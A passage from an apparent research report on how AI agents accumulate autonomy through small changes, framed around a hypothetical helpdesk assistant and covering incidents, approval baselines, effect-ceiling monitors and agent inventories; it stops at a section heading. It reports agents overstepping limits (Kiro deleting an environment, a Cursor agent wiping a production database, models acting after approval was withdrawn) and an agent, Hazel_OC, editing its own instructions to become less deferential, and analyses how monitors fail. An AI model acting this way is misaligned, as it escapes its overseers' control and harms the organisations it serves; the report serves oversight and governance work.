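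The dispute between Drexler and Gwern depends partly on which decisions people hand over. Drexler expects competition to give people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. Gwern's economic examples, such as high-frequency trading, mostly involve fast, repeated decisions. The helpdesk's changes hand over routine account decisions, so the pressure Gwern describes could apply there even if Drexler is right about strategy. Gwern also accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters can slow the process. His argument therefore gives reason to expect that teams will keep wanting to remove approval steps, but not that they will always succeed.

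*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) updates the argument for AI that finds and repairs security flaws. It describes a shift from approving each action, to monitoring a stream of actions, to reading a summary afterwards. One cause is complacency, which earlier research found in experts as well as novices and which is hard to reduce through training. The other is speed. When software can patch a flaw in seconds, human approval is a bottleneck, and organisations will remove it. The paper recommends putting people back only where they can exercise judgement competently, since putting them back everywhere would make the complacency worse. At the helpdesk, that might mean requiring an approval click only for permission changes, if those are rare enough for someone to read each one.

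### What changed after Auto-GPT

In spring 2023, programmers began building agents out of models that companies had released as chatbots. Auto-GPT and BabyAGI put OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop that broke a goal into subtasks, worked through them, and used the model to decide what to do next and when a subtask was finished. Seth Herd reported in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* that BabyAGI took about three days to create, with GPT-4 writing the code. Herd predicted that such loops would greatly increase what models could do, but called the existing versions "pretty limited and error-prone." Somebody had already given a copy of Auto-GPT the goal of destroying humanity, and Herd judged it too stupid to get very far.

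Test results supported the low opinion of these early systems. *GAIA* (2023) introduced a benchmark of questions that are conceptually simple for people but may require web browsing, several steps and tool use. *Eliza* (2025) reports that GPT-4, the best model of the time, averaged 4% on this benchmark, and AutoGPT, which added a loop to it, averaged 5%. AutoGPT did better on the easiest questions, at 15% to GPT-4's 10%, and slightly worse on the middle level. Neither solved any of the hardest questions.

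Results were very different two years later, when *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran newer models on 165 of the GAIA questions. In the same scaffold, GPT-4.1 scored 49.7% and Claude Opus 4 scored 64.8%. AutoGPT faced a different set of questions, so these scores do not measure progress since 2023 exactly. But the two newer models had the same scaffold and questions, so the difference of 15 percentage points came from changing the model alone. Developers have since released stronger models.

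Herd later gave two main reasons why agents had taken longer than expected. Models did not reason well step by step until developers trained them specifically for it, and agents read web pages poorly until they could process images.

In 2023, a team that carelessly added a loop usually got a system that failed. Those failures provided accidental protection, and better models have removed much of it. None of the helpdesk's eight changes replaces the model, but real companies replace theirs routinely. With a weak model, the retry loop from change 5 might give up after two failed repairs. A stronger model in the same loop might find a third approach that works, using permissions the team had forgotten about. A team that changes the model therefore has reason to recheck every path in the system, even if the graph is unchanged.

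### Whether the scaffold only exposes what training put there

The same results support an objection to the idea that small additions can create an agent. Loops did little for GPT-4 and far more for models trained to reason in steps, so perhaps training produces the goal-directed behaviour and the scaffold only allows the model to show it. Gwern remarks that even GPT-3 could imitate agents well, although it had learned only to predict text. On this view, the company acquired its agent when it chose the model, and the eight changes only gave that agent ways to act.

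The objection is probably right about where much of the ability comes from, but it is less persuasive as a reason to stop examining the additions. However goal-directed its model, version 0 could not reset a password, though it might give an employee bad or manipulative advice. An approval covers what a system may bring about, and the scaffold determines most of that. If anything, the objection is a reason for more caution, because if the model already tends to pursue goals, a team cannot assume that a new tool is harmless just because the tool itself contains no intelligence.

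Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view from a study of real incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. They argue that a system's configuration determined the form of a failure more often than its model's competence did. In one example, a journalist asked OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. If Operator had been able to report what it found but not buy anything, the journalist would have received a list.

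The example is convincing, but Wang, Zhu and colleagues worked from reports of past incidents and did not run an experiment comparing one model in two configurations. Although the GAIA scores come from a controlled comparison, they measure success at answering questions, which is weak evidence about harm. The evidence suggests that both the model and the scaffold matter, but does not show how much each contributes.

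### What the documented cases show

Even if small additions can produce an agent in principle, it is a separate question whether this has happened. Public accounts of AI agents exceeding their authority tend to mix three different causes:

- Accumulation, where several changes that each seemed acceptable combine into something nobody approved.
- Inherited access, where an agent receives all at once whatever a person or another system was able to do.
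- Misconfiguration, where someone sets a permission more broadly than they meant to.

In the best-known recent case, in December 2025, an engineer at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, assigned Amazon's coding agent Kiro to fix a bug. According to Wang, Zhu and colleagues, Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated permissions, which let it bypass the two-person sign-off that production changes normally need. Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, and an AWS service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours.

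Amazon disputes much of the press account. In a public reply to the *Financial Times*, which had reported the outage in February 2026, the company blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls," rather than AI, and said the same problem could have arisen with any developer tool or a manual action. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customers contacted the company about it. GeekWire reported that the newspaper had blamed Amazon's AI tools for at least two outages; Amazon called the claim of a second one "entirely false." An AWS spokesperson said that Kiro by default requests authorisation before any action, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*.

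The two explanations are compatible, because a role can be too broad and an agent can then inherit all of its permissions. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same outage. Wang, Zhu and colleagues add that Kiro also took over the engineer's position in the approval process, so the process did not involve a second person as intended. Amazon's remedy included mandatory peer review for production access, which brings a second person back into the process. Neither account describes a tool that gained its powers one component at a time.

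A case at the software company PocketOS is closer to plain misconfiguration. An agent in the coding tool Cursor was doing a routine task when it used an access token that someone had issued for managing web domains. The token also allowed deletion of production data, and the agent deleted the company's production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds.

The nearest real counterpart to the helpdesk is a flaw in ServiceNow's products, which include a chatbot interface and AI agents. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Aaron Costello, of the security firm AppOmni, discovered the flaw and disclosed it in October 2025. It also reported that updates fixing the flaw are available and that there is no evidence anyone exploited it. In CX Today's *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents*, Costello explains that insecure configurations made it possible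 to launch malicious agent actions from a standard chatbot, including creating accounts with full privileges. This resembles the helpdesk at version 7, where an ordinary entry point leads to powerful actions. But a security flaw and insecure settings caused the problem, so the case does not show a series of sensible decisions going wrong.

Individual cases might simply be unrepresentative. The broadest collection so far is the one Wang, Zhu and colleagues published in November 2026. They started from 3,754 records in two public repositories of AI incidents and kept 695 in which a deployed agent failed in its interaction with people. They classed 453 of these as low autonomy, meaning that a person took part in each of the agent's contributions, and 242 as high autonomy. They then identified 12 kinds of failure, all of which occurred at both levels. Three kinds develop over time:

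| Failure over time | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's behaviour drifts from its role or from what users want | 56 | 43 | 13 | Over three weeks, customers talked a Claude agent running an office vending business into zero prices |
| Authority given for one purpose extends to others | 44 | 16 | 28 | Kiro inherited an engineer's permissions |
| People come to depend on the agent | 54 | 49 | 5 | A Tesla driver's hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes Autopilot was on during a fatal trip |

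An incident can appear in more than one row. The 44 cases of overextended authority, about 6% of the collection, come closest to the helpdesk's problem, but not all of them involve additions. Besides Kiro, they include Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which kept returning cached material from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. The permission remained after the conditions that justified it had changed, but nobody had added anything to the assistant. The cases of behavioural drift are no better evidence of accumulation. The vending agent changed its behaviour because customers persuaded it, and there is no mention of new tools or permissions in the account.

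Wang, Zhu and colleagues caution that their counts cover only failures that became public and don't show how often each failure happens. Organisations seldom publicise problems they catch internally, and the repositories do not record how autonomous an agent was, whether an approval step existed or how many actions followed the last human input. If a company had slowly assembled an agent by accident, such a repository could list a single bad action and none of the changes that led to it.

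*Model Medicine* (2026) contains the most direct report of accumulation. An operator gave an agent called Hazel_OC permission to edit the file containing its own instructions. Over 30 days, the agent's edits built on one another and consistently made it more autonomous and less deferential. The operator did not know about most of the edits until the agent compared the old and new versions. A single anecdote is weak evidence, and this case differs from the helpdesk because Hazel_OC was already an agent when the month began and made the changes itself.

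The argument that well-meaning teams can build such an agent through small additions therefore rests mainly on the logic of paths and on how ordinary each step is. Wang, Hou and colleagues found 238 risky paths, so dangerous combinations do exist in real programs. However, an investigator cannot tell from a single snapshot of source code whether a developer designed such a path in an afternoon or a team assembled it over a year without noticing. That would require a dated record of each change and of what someone had approved beforehand.

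## Recording what was approved and comparing every change with it

The helpdesk's only record of its approval is the phrase "question-answering aid", which is too vague to compare later versions with. To measure how much the assistant has changed, a reviewer needs a fuller description of version 0, recorded on the day of the approval.

### What an approved baseline contains

Software engineers have long kept such descriptions, a practice they call configuration management. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) divides the practice into four activities: identifying a system's parts, controlling changes to them, recording their status, and auditing the result. This works well for source code, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its prompts, model, tools and policies. Quessadda-Vial compared five platforms for building and monitoring AI applications. All five store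 past versions of prompts, but none has a built-in baseline of the whole configuration that nobody can alter later. A team using one of them can look up the prompt it used in March, but has to reconstruct the tools, permissions and approval settings from that time itself.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, list what an organisation should record when it registers an agent. The list includes the owner, purpose, model, memory stores, data sources and allowed tools, along with the agent's right to create other agents and the thresholds at which a person must approve an action. To detect a crossing, a reviewer also needs to know what can start the system and which effects it must never cause. A full record for version 0 might look like this:

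| Entry | What the record holds for version 0 | First change that departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Answering staff questions about IT | 4 |
| Model | Provider, model name and version | None |
| Instructions | Full text of the prompt, including "answer only from the manual" | 1 |
| Tools and data | The manual, and no tools | 1 |
| Permissions | None | 1 |
| Memory | Nothing kept after an answer | 2 |
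| Delegation | None | 8 |
| Triggers | An employee types a question | 7 |
| Human steps | An employee reads the answer and carries out any repair | 4 |
| Forbidden effects | Altering an account, running a program, or contacting anyone outside the company | 4 |

Changes 1 to 3 depart from the record without crossing the line, because the assistant still only answers questions. (Which departures call for a review is a separate decision.)

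The entry for forbidden effects should name results rather than tools. "Must not call the permissions tool" would allow a new script that edits permissions another way, whereas "must not change who can open a folder" covers both the tool and the script.

The record also has to match the running system, so someone must watch for changes other than new code. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email, files or payments without a software release. They recommend reapproving an agent, or revising its permissions, when it gains a tool, when a tool's interface changes, or when it delegates. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a review that compares written descriptions of each version's permissions, tools, memory access and approval policies. The survey distinguishes this review from integrity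 checks, which confirm which software package a supplier distributed but not whether anyone approved its behaviour.

### Why comparing with the previous version fails

Suppose the company rates autonomy on a scale from 0 to 100, and each of the eight changes adds 4 points. A rule that rejects any single change above 5 points would allow all eight, leaving the assistant 32 points above version 0. A rule that allows at most 15 points above version 0 would allow the first three changes, which bring the total increase to 12 points, and reject the fourth, which would bring it to 16. In general, a limit of *s* points per change allows a total increase of up to *n* × *s* points after *n* changes, while a limit measured from a fixed baseline stays the same however many changes the team makes.

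But the baseline moves whenever a responsible person approves a new version. If the head of IT reapproves the assistant three times, each time at 15 points above the previous baseline, and the team then uses up the next 15, the assistant will be 60 points above version 0 without anyone having broken a rule.

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, calculates a similar sum for agents that rewrite their own prompts and tools and may lose abilities by doing so. Lonkar requires a "bridge test" that compares each new reference version with the one it replaces. The total loss since the original version then cannot exceed the tolerances of all the bridge tests plus the current tolerance, except with a chosen probability of error. This limit holds only if the measure and the kinds of task stay the same. The helpdesk could use this idea by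 keeping version 0 on file and showing the running total to whoever signs the next approval.

Even an accurate total doesn't reflect risks that arise only when changes are combined. Suppose the team adds only the reset tool, auto-approval and the email trigger to version 0. At 4 points each they total 12, under the limit of 15, yet a stranger's email can now alter accounts. Three extra manuals to search would also total 12 but do little harm, so any limit that blocks the dangerous additions also blocks the manuals. The company could give the trigger more points, but that would overrate a trigger on an assistant that can only quote the manual.

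### A fixed ceiling on effects

In their July 2026 paper, Zhang and Zhang use sets of effects instead of scores. They ask when a permission that a user has already given, called a grant, should survive a change in the agent or its task. Their model has four steps:

1. The user fixes an effect ceiling, *B*, which is the set of all effects the agent may ever cause under this grant. The user also sets a starting authority within *B* and a transition envelope, which lists the kinds of change the grant can survive.
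2. Before each action that matters, a monitor outside the agent's control checks every change since the grant began. If any of them falls outside the envelope, the monitor suspends the grant.
3. The software proposes the authority that the current task needs, and the monitor removes anything outside the ceiling. In symbols, *P* = *P*<sub>proposed</sub> ∩ *B*, where *P* is the active authority and ∩ keeps only the effects that appear in both sets.
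4. The monitor admits the action if the effects it requests lie within *P* and it respects any other limits in the grant, such as a maximum number of actions.

For example, *B* might contain reading tickets and resetting passwords. If the software proposes reading tickets, resetting passwords and changing permissions, *P* contains only the first two. Active authority can shrink at any time, but it can grow only within *B* and only when the evidence specified in the grant supports the increase. Only the user can replace *B*, by issuing a new grant.

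The envelope and the ceiling catch different problems. If a supplier replaces the model behind an assistant, the possible effects may stay the same, but the user has not evaluated the new system. The monitor therefore suspends the grant unless the envelope covers a change of model. If the software proposes more authority than the ceiling allows, the monitor trims the proposal and work continues.

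Zhang and Zhang describe six overlapping classes of change, or "mutation", that can make a grant stale:

| Class | Examples | Helpdesk changes |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | A new model, new instructions, lasting memory, or a change to the scaffold | 2, 5 and 7 |
| Capability | A new tool, service or credential | 1, 3 and 4 |
| Delegation | A new sub-agent, or a change to an existing one | 8 |
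| Task or phase | Moving from testing to deployment, or from drafting to sending | 4, from advice to repair |
| Trust context | Text from a web page or email becoming a lasting influence | 7, combined with the memory from 2 |
| Enforcement | A weaker approval rule, sandbox or log | 6 |

A change in one of these classes does not automatically end a grant. A sensible envelope for the helpdesk might let the team correct the prompt's wording but not switch off an approval step.

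### What the theorem guarantees

Zhang and Zhang prove that, under certain conditions, no series of changes can let an agent cause a protected effect outside the ceilings that users have issued. They call this result non-amplification. In its compact form, the proof rests on one chain:

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ *P* ⊆ *B*

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". The monitor checks that the requested effects lie within *P*, and *P* lies within *B* because of how the monitor computes it. That an action's actual effects lie within its requested effects is an assumption. The theorem depends on four main conditions:

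- Complete mediation means that every protected effect has to pass through the monitor.
- Sound description means that an action never does more than the monitor believes it will do.
- Attenuating delegation means that an agent handing over a subtask passes on no more authority than it holds and the subtask needs.
- Monitor integrity means that the agent cannot alter the monitor, its records or its rules.

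The detailed version also requires the monitor to apply its rules correctly and to attribute each action to a single grant, so an agent cannot combine two narrow grants to justify an action that neither covers.

The guarantee fails without sound descriptions. For example, a coding agent might have permission to edit a program and run tests on its own machine. The scaffold then loads a network tool without notifying the monitor. When the agent asks to run a test, the monitor classifies the request as a local action and allows it, but the test sends its output to an outside server. The monitor has applied its rule correctly to an outdated description of the system, and the same failure can recur any number of times.

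The theorem covers individual effects but not the flow of information between them. If *B* allowed both reading the staff directory and replying to emails, the assistant could still leak the directory.

Combinations of changes also remain difficult. An envelope might permit a new software library and an edited configuration file that are each harmless alone but together open a network connection. Zhang and Zhang call this "compositional drift" and consider it the main open problem in their model.

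Their cautious solution is for the monitor to estimate, before each action, everything the system could now bring about through a series of permitted actions. No program can calculate this exactly for every agent that runs arbitrary code, so the monitor has to overestimate and will sometimes block harmless work. For an assistant with only a few tools, the monitor could base its estimate on a graph of the paths from input to effect.

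### When the task changes but the system does not

Comparing configurations cannot detect every stale approval. Zhang and Zhang describe a coding agent that has been editing and testing a program and is about to push its work to a shared repository. Its model, memory, scaffold and tool list have not changed, but it cannot push without changing a remote system, which no local test required. The same problem arises when an agent moves from testing to deployment, because a user who agreed to tests has not necessarily agreed to a release.

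The paper demonstrates this with a constructed case, which shows that the problem is possible but not that it is common. An everyday version could occur at the helpdesk. An employee asks version 4 of the assistant why a colleague cannot open a folder. The assistant reads the ticket history, explains, and then proposes changing the folder's permissions. No component has changed between the explanation and the proposal, but permission to diagnose a fault does not include permission to repair it. Zhang and Zhang therefore treat the phase of a task as part of what the user authorised, and recommend an explicit check when the phase changes.

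A task can also come to need less authority. If a local check replaces an online one, the agent no longer needs to send data out, so *P* can shrink.

### Hashes, tool lists and track records

A company could instead tie its approval to a hash, a short code computed from a file. Editing even one character of the file changes the hash. A hash of the system's entire state would reveal every change the company can see, but many harmless changes would also void the approval. From version 2 onwards, the assistant saves notes about staff problems, so the approval might lapse several times a day, and managers would probably start renewing it without thinking. A hash of the components also wouldn't show that a task had moved from testing to deployment.

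Hashing only the tool list causes fewer interruptions. In Zhou (2026), *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, an agent carries a certificate containing a hash of its tools, their versions and their permissions. If the current hash differs, the agent loses access until a person or organisation authorises it again. The check takes about 97 microseconds in the basic version.

Zhou leaves memories and user preferences out of the hash because they affect which actions an agent chooses, not which ones it can take. A tool list would show the helpdesk's reset tool but not its retry loop or email trigger, and it would show the auto-approval only if it recorded approval rules. A hash check can also reject harmless updates to a tool.

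Hashes are even less informative when a tool runs on someone else's server. For closed-source tools, Zhou's hash covers only the public description. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 59 tools from 16 published servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Over eleven weeks, seven of the tools began responding differently to the same requests without a change in version number. The changes were not necessarily harmful, but a reviewer comparing version numbers would have missed them.

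Another approach is to let good performance raise the limit. Zhang and Zhang object to this because the agent may itself produce the evidence that earns it more authority, though they do not object to giving a reliable agent more freedom below a fixed limit. If an agent can reach every level of autonomy through its own conduct, the only limit the company can guarantee is the highest level.

The helpdesk team justified change 6 by how often staff had clicked approve, but reflexive approvals are little evidence that the assistant was right. The approvals also dated from when only employees could start the assistant, so they were a poor guide to how it would handle strangers' emails after change 7.

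Test scores can hide the same problem. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) withdrew an agent's permission just before its first change in each of three customer-service tasks from an existing benchmark. Without a check to stop them, four of the five models still completed all three tasks. The official scoring gave them full credit because it examined only the final database.

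Lonkar simulated a related failure in which the evaluator scores updates too highly. Each of 3,000 simulated campaigns had ten candidate updates, and the evaluator overstated their benefit by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A rule that used the evaluator's scores uncorrected accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 campaigns, while a rule that first measured and corrected for the overstatement accepted no harmful updates.

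A company can still use performance as evidence if it also requires something the agent cannot supply, such as an independent audit or a signature from someone outside the team. Such a rule may hold back a new system that works well but has no record yet.

### Applying the model to changes 4 to 8

Under the grant for version 0, *B* contains only showing answers to employees. Change 4 exceeds it, so the monitor would refuse every reset. Suppose the head of IT then approves version 4 properly. The new ceiling allows the assistant to read tickets and the directory, answer employees, reset passwords and change permissions. The new envelope covers updates to the manual, corrections to the prompt and new notes in memory. The remaining changes would then have these results:

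| Change | Does the tool list change? | What does the ceiling block? | Does the grant survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Retry loop | No | Nothing | No |
| 6. Auto-approval | No | Nothing | No |
| 7. Email trigger | No | Replies to people outside the company | No |
| 8. Second assistant | Yes, if it counts as a tool | Running scripts | No |

Suspending the grant at change 5 may be excessive, because an employee still clicks before each repair. In Zhang and Zhang's model, a grant can include a budget for protected actions. The head of IT could add retries to the envelope and allow, say, three account changes per ticket.

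Change 6 shows why a ceiling is not enough. A password reset has the same effect on an account whether or not somebody approved it first, so *B* doesn't distinguish manually approved resets from auto-approved ones, but the envelope does, because auto-approval weakens enforcement. For changes of this kind, Zhang and Zhang recommend blocking the agent by default and requiring an update from outside its control. The helpdesk would also need to keep the setting out of the IT team's control.

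With change 7, the ceiling would stop the assistant from replying to a stranger but not from altering an account at the stranger's request. If the head of IT had included new triggers in the envelope, perhaps because a trigger seemed harmless at version 0, the grant would have remained valid. The monitor could then prevent the unwanted change only by checking the whole path or by judging whether the request served an authorised purpose.

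For change 8, the theorem guarantees less than the head of IT wants. The second assistant has approval from another department to run scripts. The theorem guarantees only that each effect falls within some ceiling that a user issued, and the other department's ceiling would satisfy that condition. The helpdesk stays within its own limits only if the second assistant runs each helpdesk request under the helpdesk's authority, which does not include scripts.

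### Checking again at the moment of action

An approval can become outdated while an action is waiting. Continuous authorisation addresses this by recalculating what an agent may do as conditions change. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, an agent's authority depends on evidence that is valid and applies to current conditions. A trading agent tested in calm markets might lose the right to trade alone during a severe disruption, then regain it when new evidence supports that. The person or organisation the agent acts for still sets the upper limit on its authority.

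The system numbers each state of the agent's authority. In the paper's example, an order is approved under number 41 and enters a queue. New evidence then lowers the trading limit, and the number becomes 42. When the order is about to be executed, the system rejects it because its approval has expired. The design was tested only on a simulated trading system.

Santos-Grueiro provides evidence that approvals outlive their conditions in real products, drawing on 17 security advisories for three agent products. The flaws have all since been fixed. In twelve cases, the product did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, the approval survived a later change. In one of these, a user's approval of a configuration entry still applied after somebody edited the entry. These cases are evidence that the failure occurs, but they don't measure how often.

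The same study tested whether models would notice such changes themselves. Their instructions permitted an action only while the approval and its conditions still held. In each of 36 runs per model, the researcher either withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. Without a notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without authority in 25 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With a notice, those counts fell to 1 and 0. Two smaller models improved less, from 34 to 10 and from 26 to 15.

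An instruction in the prompt is therefore a weak substitute for a check at the service that carries out the action. Santos-Grueiro's check blocked every unauthorised change and added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took around 50 milliseconds.

A system can check authority again without asking a person again. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) proposes reusing an approval while its conditions remain valid and grouping related operations into one request. An agent that needs broader access would make a separate request. At the helpdesk, a person could approve every attempt to unlock one employee's account with one click, but would have to approve a permission change separately.

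### Untested assumptions

Complete mediation can be hard to achieve. If the scripts from change 8 can reach the account database directly, a monitor attached to the reset tool will miss whatever they alter there. Santos-Grueiro's proofs also require every protected effect to pass through the check. Surapani and colleagues list enforcement at the moment of action among the field's main unresolved gaps.

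Reliable descriptions of a tool's effects are also hard to obtain. Chen and colleagues can detect that a tool has changed by comparing its responses with recorded ones, but they can't detect a change that makes it secretly copy data elsewhere while responding as before. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* lists indirect effects and changing tool behaviour among the open problems. A description can also become incomplete while the tool stays the same, for example if the finance team started relying on account permissions for approving payments.

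Evidence from real deployments is scarce. Zhang and Zhang present a formal model and have not measured how often grants become stale in practice. They propose replaying tasks while changing the agent in controlled ways, and counting how often old grants persist, actions exceed the original limits, harmless changes cause a suspension, and users must approve again. They also have no general method for choosing *B*. A high ceiling offers little protection, and a low one could bring back the constant approval requests that led the helpdesk to make change 6.

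## Finding the systems and scoring their autonomy from code

A reviewer can compare a system with its approved baseline only if somebody knows the system exists. The helpdesk assistant is on the IT department's list, though its entry still describes version 0. Other departments may be running agents that are not on any list. The reviewer therefore has to look for unregistered agents and correct outdated entries.

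### How common unregistered agents are

The best-known figures come from a survey commissioned by Token Security, a security vendor with a stake in the results, and presented in Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026). According to SecurityBrief New Zealand's *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (2026), 418 IT and security professionals took part. Of these, 82% had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. Yet 68% said they had strong visibility into their agents, so at least half of the respondents claimed strong visibility despite having found an unknown agent.

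The headline slightly overstates the result, because respondents reported past discoveries, which don't show that they have unknown agents now. A company that searches harder will also discover more. The survey is better evidence that lists are often incomplete than of how many agents are missing from them.

An organization can also know that an agent exists without knowing what it does. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, in which 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. These figures also call for some caution, because the article relies for comment on an executive at Illumio, another security vendor.

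### Where to look

No single record reveals every kind of agent:

| Where to look | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Permission grants and credentials | Outside services with access to mail or files, and keys or service accounts with no known owner | Agents that work under an employee's own login |
| Network traffic | Calls from the company's network to AI providers | Personal devices, home networks and personal accounts |
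| Code repositories | Programs that call a model and act on its output | Agents built without code, and settings kept elsewhere |
| Connector lists and agent-building platforms | Agents that staff built or connected inside a known product | Agents on platforms nobody thought to check |
| Security software on laptops | Agents and tool servers running on the machine | Machines without the software |

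Permission grants are a sensible place to start. When an employee connects an outside AI service to a work account and clicks "allow", the service receives a token that keeps its access open, and the company's identity system logs the grant. ScrambleID's *Shadow AI Agents* recommends sorting these grants by date and breadth, then reviewing any that cover mail, files, calendars or the staff directory and have no known owner. ScrambleID, a vendor, calls this the most productive search, but offers that as advice, not as a measured result.

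Network logs can reveal some agents that have no such grant. When a server calls an AI provider with no browser open, the calls are more likely to come from a program than from a person chatting. But Obsidian Security's *The AI Agents Your Security Tools Can’t See* points out that these logs cover only traffic on networks the company manages.

Companies therefore have to combine sources. *AI agent discovery*, product documentation from the identity company Okta, describes separate connections for agents running on laptops, agents built in Salesforce or Microsoft products, and AI services that employees use in a browser.

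Finding agents in code repositories is difficult because a team may never have called its system an agent. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) searched GitHub for terms such as "AI agent" and "coding agent". It kept only the 157 projects that connected to a language model, contained something a user could run or install, and gave the model at least one way to act, such as calling tools, editing files or keeping state between runs.

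A company could apply the same tests to its own repositories without the search terms. Version 0 of the helpdesk assistant would fail the third test because the model can only answer, but Version 1 would pass if the model can call the new ticket search. If the company repeated the tests every few months, it would see the assistant newly passing long before the assistant could alter an account.

Repositories show some components much better than others. In *Loop Engineering* (2026), a study of how developers set up repeating agents, 322 of the 323 triggers found were GitHub Actions workflows, which are files that set when GitHub runs something. The study found far less evidence of the other parts of a loop, and none of the inspected repositories contained a statement of how autonomous its loops were. The helpdesk's email trigger might not appear in a repository if the team switched it on in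 a mail connector's settings.

Several of the helpdesk's changes would leave traces outside the code. Change 3 needs access to the directory, change 4 needs an account that can alter other accounts, and change 7 needs access to a mailbox. But change 6, the auto-approval, needs no new credential and contacts no new service, so even a thorough search of the company's permission grants and network traffic could find nothing to distinguish version 6 from version 5.

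### What the AI Agent Index covers

Public lists of agents are of limited help with this problem. The best known is the AI Agent Index, which academic researchers compile mostly from public documents. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) described 67 systems available at the end of 2024. It gave each named system one entry, even if the system had several releases or could run on different models, so it did not track gradual changes such as a product gaining tools from one release to the next.

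*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covered fewer systems in more depth, with 45 fields of information on each of 30 agents as of 31 December 2025. To qualify, an agent had to be a public product, make at least three tool calls on its own, have write access to a computer, and handle a range of tasks from loosely worded instructions. No version of the helpdesk assistant would qualify, because it is internal to one company and does one kind of work.

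However, a team might well build such an assistant on one of the 13 business platforms in the Index. While a person is designing an agent on these platforms, the person makes most of the decisions and the software helps. The finished agent often runs at a much higher level of autonomy, starting whenever an email arrives or a database changes, with nobody involved in the task. Staufer and colleagues documented this pattern for six platforms, including Microsoft Copilot Studio. It matters for approval because a manager who watches a colleague build an agent is seeing the system at its least autonomous.

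HubSpot requires approval for actions by default when someone creates a Breeze Agent, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. A reviewer who records only the default would miss this exception.

The Index also shows how little a buyer can learn from public documents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related fields. The gaps were widest for business platforms, where 69 of 104 fields had none. The researchers did not test the agents, and they described the most capable version that a customer could readily configure. The helpdesk team can therefore learn from the Index what its platform makes possible, but not which options the team has switched on.

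### From a list to a comparable record

Listing a system by name shows little about its autonomy. In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) propose a more useful entry, modelled on the bill of materials that software companies use to list a product's components. An ordinary software bill would list the helpdesk's code libraries but not its power to change permissions. Theirs records tools, memory, credentials, approval steps, delegation and level of autonomy in a fixed format, so a program can compare two versions.

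Dutta and Moharir filled in the record for each of 13 open-source agents and then altered the records in 33 ways, for example by adding a tool, removing an approval step or switching off logging. Their program identified all 33 changes correctly. Because they edited the records directly, the test doesn't show that the program can detect changes nobody records. If the helpdesk team switched on auto-approval without updating its record, the program would compare two identical files and miss the change. They acknowledge that their method depends on accurate declarations.

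They also tried two formulas for turning a record into a risk score. The formulas ranked the agents in a broadly similar order, with a correlation of 0.73, but gave an agent the same label, such as "moderate" or "high", only 46% of the time. A company could reasonably use such scores to decide which systems to review first, but if it required fresh approval for every high-risk agent, the choice of formula would heavily affect which agents needed approval.

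### Reading autonomy from the code

A reviewer can check what a team has declared by reading the code. Cihon and colleagues devised a method for scoring autonomy from the scaffold's code and settings without running the system. The method is inexpensive, cannot cause an accident, and works before launch. They developed it for AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents.

The method scores five attributes. Actions and environment measure the impact a system could have, while orchestration, human-in-the-loop and observability measure how much oversight people keep. Each has three levels, and the rater looks for particular settings, which appear below in brackets:

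| Attribute and AutoGen setting | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions: `code_execution_config` | Conversation only (False) | Specific tools set up in advance (False, and the instructions include "execute the function") | Any action that code can perform (nothing sets it to False) |
| Environment: `use_docker` and `browser_config` | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power (Docker on, no browser settings) | A container protects the host machine (Docker on, browser settings present) | Access to the internet and the host machine (Docker off) |
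| Orchestration: `max_rounds` or `max_consecutive_auto_reply` | Interactions follow a fixed course (1 or less, or never called) | Interactions vary but must end (more than 1) | Interactions can continue indefinitely (no limit set) |
| Human-in-the-loop: `human_input_mode` | Agents always consult the user (ALWAYS) | Agents consult the user about when to stop (TERMINATE, or a mixture) | Agents never consult the user (NEVER) |
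| Observability: code for logs and displays | Users get a dashboard or explanations (a display) | The system keeps logs (caching, logging or tracing) | No logs (nothing of the kind) |

Docker is software that runs a program in a container, an isolated space that prevents the program from directly altering the machine it runs on. "Memory" in the environment row means the computer's working memory, not the notes an assistant saves between tasks.

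A setting missing from the code can mean high autonomy. An application that never mentions `code_execution_config` gets the highest score for actions, and one that sets no limit on rounds gets the highest score for orchestration. A reviewer who searches only for settings that switch something on will miss both, so reviewers have to know the framework's defaults. A framework update that changed a default could also change an application's behavior without any change to the application's own code.

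### How well the raters agreed

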